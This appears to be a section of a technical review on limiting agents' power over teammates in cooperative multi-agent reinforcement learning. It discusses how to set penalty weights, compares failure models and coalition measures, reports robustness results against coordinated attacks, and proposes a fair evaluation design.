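A penalty weight λ that works in one task may not suit another. Suppose a teammate could spoil a soup worth 20 points at any of 10 steps, so the soup contributes 200 to total power. If the simulator splits every step into two, the teammate could spoil it at any of 20 steps. The soup's contribution then rises to 400, and λ must halve to have the same effect. Piazza and colleagues also describe suitable weights as sensitive to the environment, and their λ is on a different scale from Li and Dennis's.

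### Letting training set the weight

Filippini (2026) notes in *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* that designers usually choose such weights by hand, and proposes learning them instead. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right balance between task reward and a bonus may change between tasks, stages of training or states.

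Alternatively, the designer can set a limit and let training find the weight λ that enforces it, as Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) do in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. The limit is the largest loss the designer will accept under attack, as a share η of the agent's normal return. After each batch of episodes, training raises λ if the estimated loss exceeds the limit and otherwise lowers it, but never below zero.

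The tests used single simulated robots with disturbed sensor readings, so the results apply to power in teams only by analogy. For one type of penalty, learning the weight raised the worst return under attack from 3,796 to 4,802 on one robot and from 401 to 3,866 on another. On a third robot, the worst return fell slightly and the normal return dropped from 3,555 to 2,276. The designer still has to choose the limit, η. A limit of 20 per cent gave the most consistent results, and a stricter one sometimes made them worse. One version scored 888 under attack at 10 per cent and 4,680 at 20 per cent.

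A similar limit on total power might make λ oscillate in Close-Pot-Far-Pot. Suppose the limit is 100, and each update changes λ by 0.001 times the excess. If λ starts at 0 and the team's total power is 217, one update raises λ to 0.117, which is enough to favour the private pots. Total power then falls to 86, so λ drops by 0.014 per update. After three updates it is 0.075, below the break-even weight, and the middle pot becomes attractive again. Real agents would take longer to switch, but λ could still keep rising and falling, because neither arrangement has a power of exactly 100.

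*Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) uses feasible return, which is the best task reward among all the saved versions of a team that stay within the limit. A designer could use this measure to keep the private-pot team even if later training replaces it.

Experiments with Co2PO also illustrate the risk of enforcing a limit too early. On tasks where robots had to reach target speeds safely, the standard method with a learned λ had an average feasible return of 1,593, compared with 1,709 for Co2PO, which tolerated more violations early in training. Co2PO also lets agents warn each other of hazards, so the early tolerance may not explain the whole gain. But SBPR had a similar problem in the Explosion kitchen when its attacks were effective from the start.

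No penalty weight can enforce a limit that the agents cannot meet. For example, if the kitchen had only the shared pot and the limit on power were zero, the weight λ would keep rising until the cooks stopped making soup.

The designer could instead limit the loss of task reward. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) does this for a bonus that encourages agents to explore. At each step, the method compares the team's progress on the task with the amount by which the agent's bonus exceeds a target, and the policy update follows whichever is smaller. When the team falls behind on the task, the update ignores the bonus. The target then moves towards the bonus earned in the most exploratory episode among those with above-par task reward. The method needs no weight between the task reward and the bonus.

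Nobody appears to have tried this with power. A rule that allows no loss of task reward would probably keep the cooks at the middle pot, because they make one fewer soup with private pots. It would likely still favour the follower who copies the leader over the one who always goes left, since copying removes power without reducing the reward. A designer willing to lose 10 per cent of the reward could relax the rule to allow that loss.

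### Hostile, random or stopped

Worst-case damage is a sensible measure if someone might take over an agent, but a broken sensor won't necessarily lead the agent to the most harmful action. Suppose a teammate has six possible actions. In one arrangement, a single action would lose the team 12 points and the others none. In another, five actions would lose 3 points each and the sixth none, because almost any departure from the routine holds up the work. The first arrangement has the greater worst-case damage, but an action picked uniformly at random would lose more points on average in the second (2.5 rather than 2).

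| Failure | Loss if one action costs 12 | Loss if five actions cost 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 12 | 3 |
| Random action | 2 | 2.5 |
| Standing still (if harmless only in the first arrangement) | 0 | 3 |

A worst-case penalty strongly favours the second arrangement, while a penalty based on random actions or stoppages favours the first. PRIM could instead measure the effect of either random actions or stoppages by replacing the adversary's choice in its simulated step with a random action or with "stay". It would then no longer need to train an adversary.

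### Combining several teammates

If one of four teammates could take 8 points from an agent and the others could take none, the mean power is 2 and the maximum is 8. If each could take 3 points, the mean and maximum are both 3. The first team therefore receives a smaller penalty than the second if the penalty is based on the mean, but a larger one if it is based on the maximum.

Whether to penalise the mean or the maximum depends on how failures arise. If every teammate has the same small chance q of failing, the expected loss is about 8q in the first team and 12q in the second, so the mean ranks them correctly. An attacker who can choose its target would cause a loss of 8 in the first team and only 3 in the second, so the maximum is better. When some teammates are less reliable than others, the designer could weight each one's power by its failure rate. Li and Dennis leave the choice to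 future work, as do Piazza and colleagues.

None of these measures detects a coalition whose members are harmless on their own. Suppose two servers can each deliver all the soup, worth 20 points. If one stops, the other takes over, so each has a power of zero, and the mean, maximum and sum are also zero. But if both stop, the team loses all 20 points.

This matters most when failures share a cause. If each server independently fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail 1 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 0.2 points. If they run the same software and a fault always stops both, both fail 10 per cent of the time and the average loss is 2 points.

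The computation needed to measure coalitions' power grows quickly. If ten teammates have six actions each, a program has to check 60 actions to cover every individual and 1,620 joint actions to cover every pair. Piazza and colleagues acknowledge that measures of individual power may miss the power of coalitions, and that training against coalitions can take a lot of computation.

### Failures that last

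One-step power misses the threat from a cook who is still carrying a tomato towards the pot. We could extend the measure by letting the teammate deviate for k steps before it returns to its policy. With six actions per step, there are 1,296 possible sequences for k = 4 and more than 60 million for k = 10, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

A learned adversary avoids the search, but PRIM would still have to simulate every deviation. For k = 10, that takes about 1,000 extra steps in a 105-step episode, compared with 105 for one-step power. The adversary also has more to learn, because it must cross the kitchen before it can do damage. Longer deviations also bring the same soup within reach at more steps, so λ would have to be lower to keep the overall penalty the same.

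Penalising longer failures can give agents a reason to keep backups. In the kitchen with the lockable door, suppose the team normally earns 1 point per step and the server stands still for 30 steps. If the door is locked, the team loses 30 points. If it is open, the other cook can take over after 5 steps and earn half a point per step, so the team loses only 17.5 points. A penalty on long stoppages therefore favours the open door, but a worst-case penalty would not, because a hostile server could begin by locking it.

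*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training against one failing agent is not enough when failures spread. The Wolfpack attack disrupts one randomly chosen agent, then spends three steps disrupting the teammates that respond most strongly. The table shows average win rates in six StarCraft battles, with five training runs per method. ROMANCE trains agents against attackers that target one agent at a time, and WALL trains them against the Wolfpack attack.

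| Training | No attack | Random attack | One agent at a time | Coordinated attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE held up well against the single-agent attacks it was trained on, but against coordinated attacks it did no better than training with random attacks. WALL did best in every column. It did not reduce performance in normal play, although the ordinary team already won almost every battle there, which left little room for improvement.

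The coordinated attack disturbs several agents at once, which explains part of the extra damage. But it did less damage when Lee and colleagues chose the agents and moments at random, so targeting matters too. Trying every moment to find the best one would have been too slow, so they trained a network to predict future states and estimate the damage from each attack. Stronger attacks were not always better for training. In one battle with eight agents, training with follow-up attacks on three teammates produced more robust teams than training with follow-up attacks on four, which disrupted learning.

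### Whose power, and whose reward

Limiting every agent equally can prevent a team from using its most productive arrangement. In the factory, four agents make 12 items as a line and 8 when they work separately. Suppose three agents make 8 as a line while the fourth makes 2 alone. If the fourth agent fails in a quarter of all shifts and the others never do, the full line averages 9 items, separate work averages 7.5, and the mixed arrangement averages 9.5. Here the designer should limit only the unreliable agent's power.

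*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own weight λ, which rises when that agent's results on the constraint fall below a threshold. Applied to power, this method would raise the weight for a cook exposed to its partner and leave the partner's weight low.

The designer must also decide which agent to penalise. Li and Dennis's objective penalises the exposed agent, so in the earlier example the helper stayed beside the shared pot and the cook moved to a private one, for 16 points. If the penalty instead falls on the agent that holds the power, then at λ = 0.5 the helper gets 20 − 10 = 10 for standing beside the shared pot and 19 for moving away. It therefore moves away, and the team earns 19 points. Subtracting the total penalty from a reward that both agents share would also make this the best outcome, and would give them identical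 rewards again.

When agents have different task rewards, a safer arrangement can benefit one agent while lowering another's reward. Suppose two companies' robots share a loading bay, and the first can take a longer route that loses it 2 points but reduces its power over the second by 8. At λ = 0.5, the detour raises the second robot's penalised return by 4, but the first robot has no reason to take it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, protecting a bystander reduced the user's reward, although in one layout they examined closely, both people still did better than with an assistant that acted at random.

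### A fair comparison

To compare these choices, researchers could train several groups of teams on the same tasks, with the same random starting states, number of training steps and amount of tuning. Equal tuning matters because tuning alone made a large difference in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

| Team trained with | What a comparison with PRIM would test |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | The effect of the penalty itself |
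| Teammates that fail at random | Whether agents need a measure of power |
| MARTA's targeted failures | Whether the penalty beats well-timed faults |
| PRIM with another measure of power | The choice of failure, duration or aggregation |

Researchers should test each method at several strengths, so that they can compare teams that earn similar task reward when all agents are working. Otherwise one method might look more robust only because its designer accepted a larger loss of task reward. The tasks should include a kitchen without private pots, where safety is harder to achieve.

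The first test would measure task reward with the usual teammates. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most testing disturbs the agents and so overlooks failures that occur without interference. They count an episode as a failure if its reward falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the team's average. Comparing teams requires a common threshold, because one based on each team's own scores would be more lenient for a team whose scores vary widely. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that low reward alone can't show whether the agents chose incompatible actions or one of them played badly.

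The same teams would then face a teammate that stops for the rest of the episode, one that acts at random, one that takes the worst action once and one that stays hostile. A further test would disable two teammates at the same time. In each case, researchers should report the remaining task reward as well as the power score.

Researchers must train hostile teammates afresh against each team, which can take a lot of computing time. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers for each method and robot, and their full evaluation of eight methods on three robots took about 33,000 processor-hours. Stoppages and random actions need no trained attacker, so researchers could test those failures in much less computing time.

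Finally, each team's members would work with agents from other training runs, drawn from one common pool so that no method has easier partners. The power penalty might improve coordination here. With ordinary training in Close-Pot-Far-Pot, the cook that uses the middle pot varies between runs. If agent 0 uses it in two of five runs and agent 1 in the other three, both cooks would go there in 6 of the 20 pairings across runs, and they could mix their ingredients. Cooks that have learned to use private pots would avoid this clash.

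Five runs per method may be too few to compare two methods. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two mean scores has a standard error of 6.3, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 20 runs each, the standard error falls to 3.2, and the same gap would be fairly convincing.
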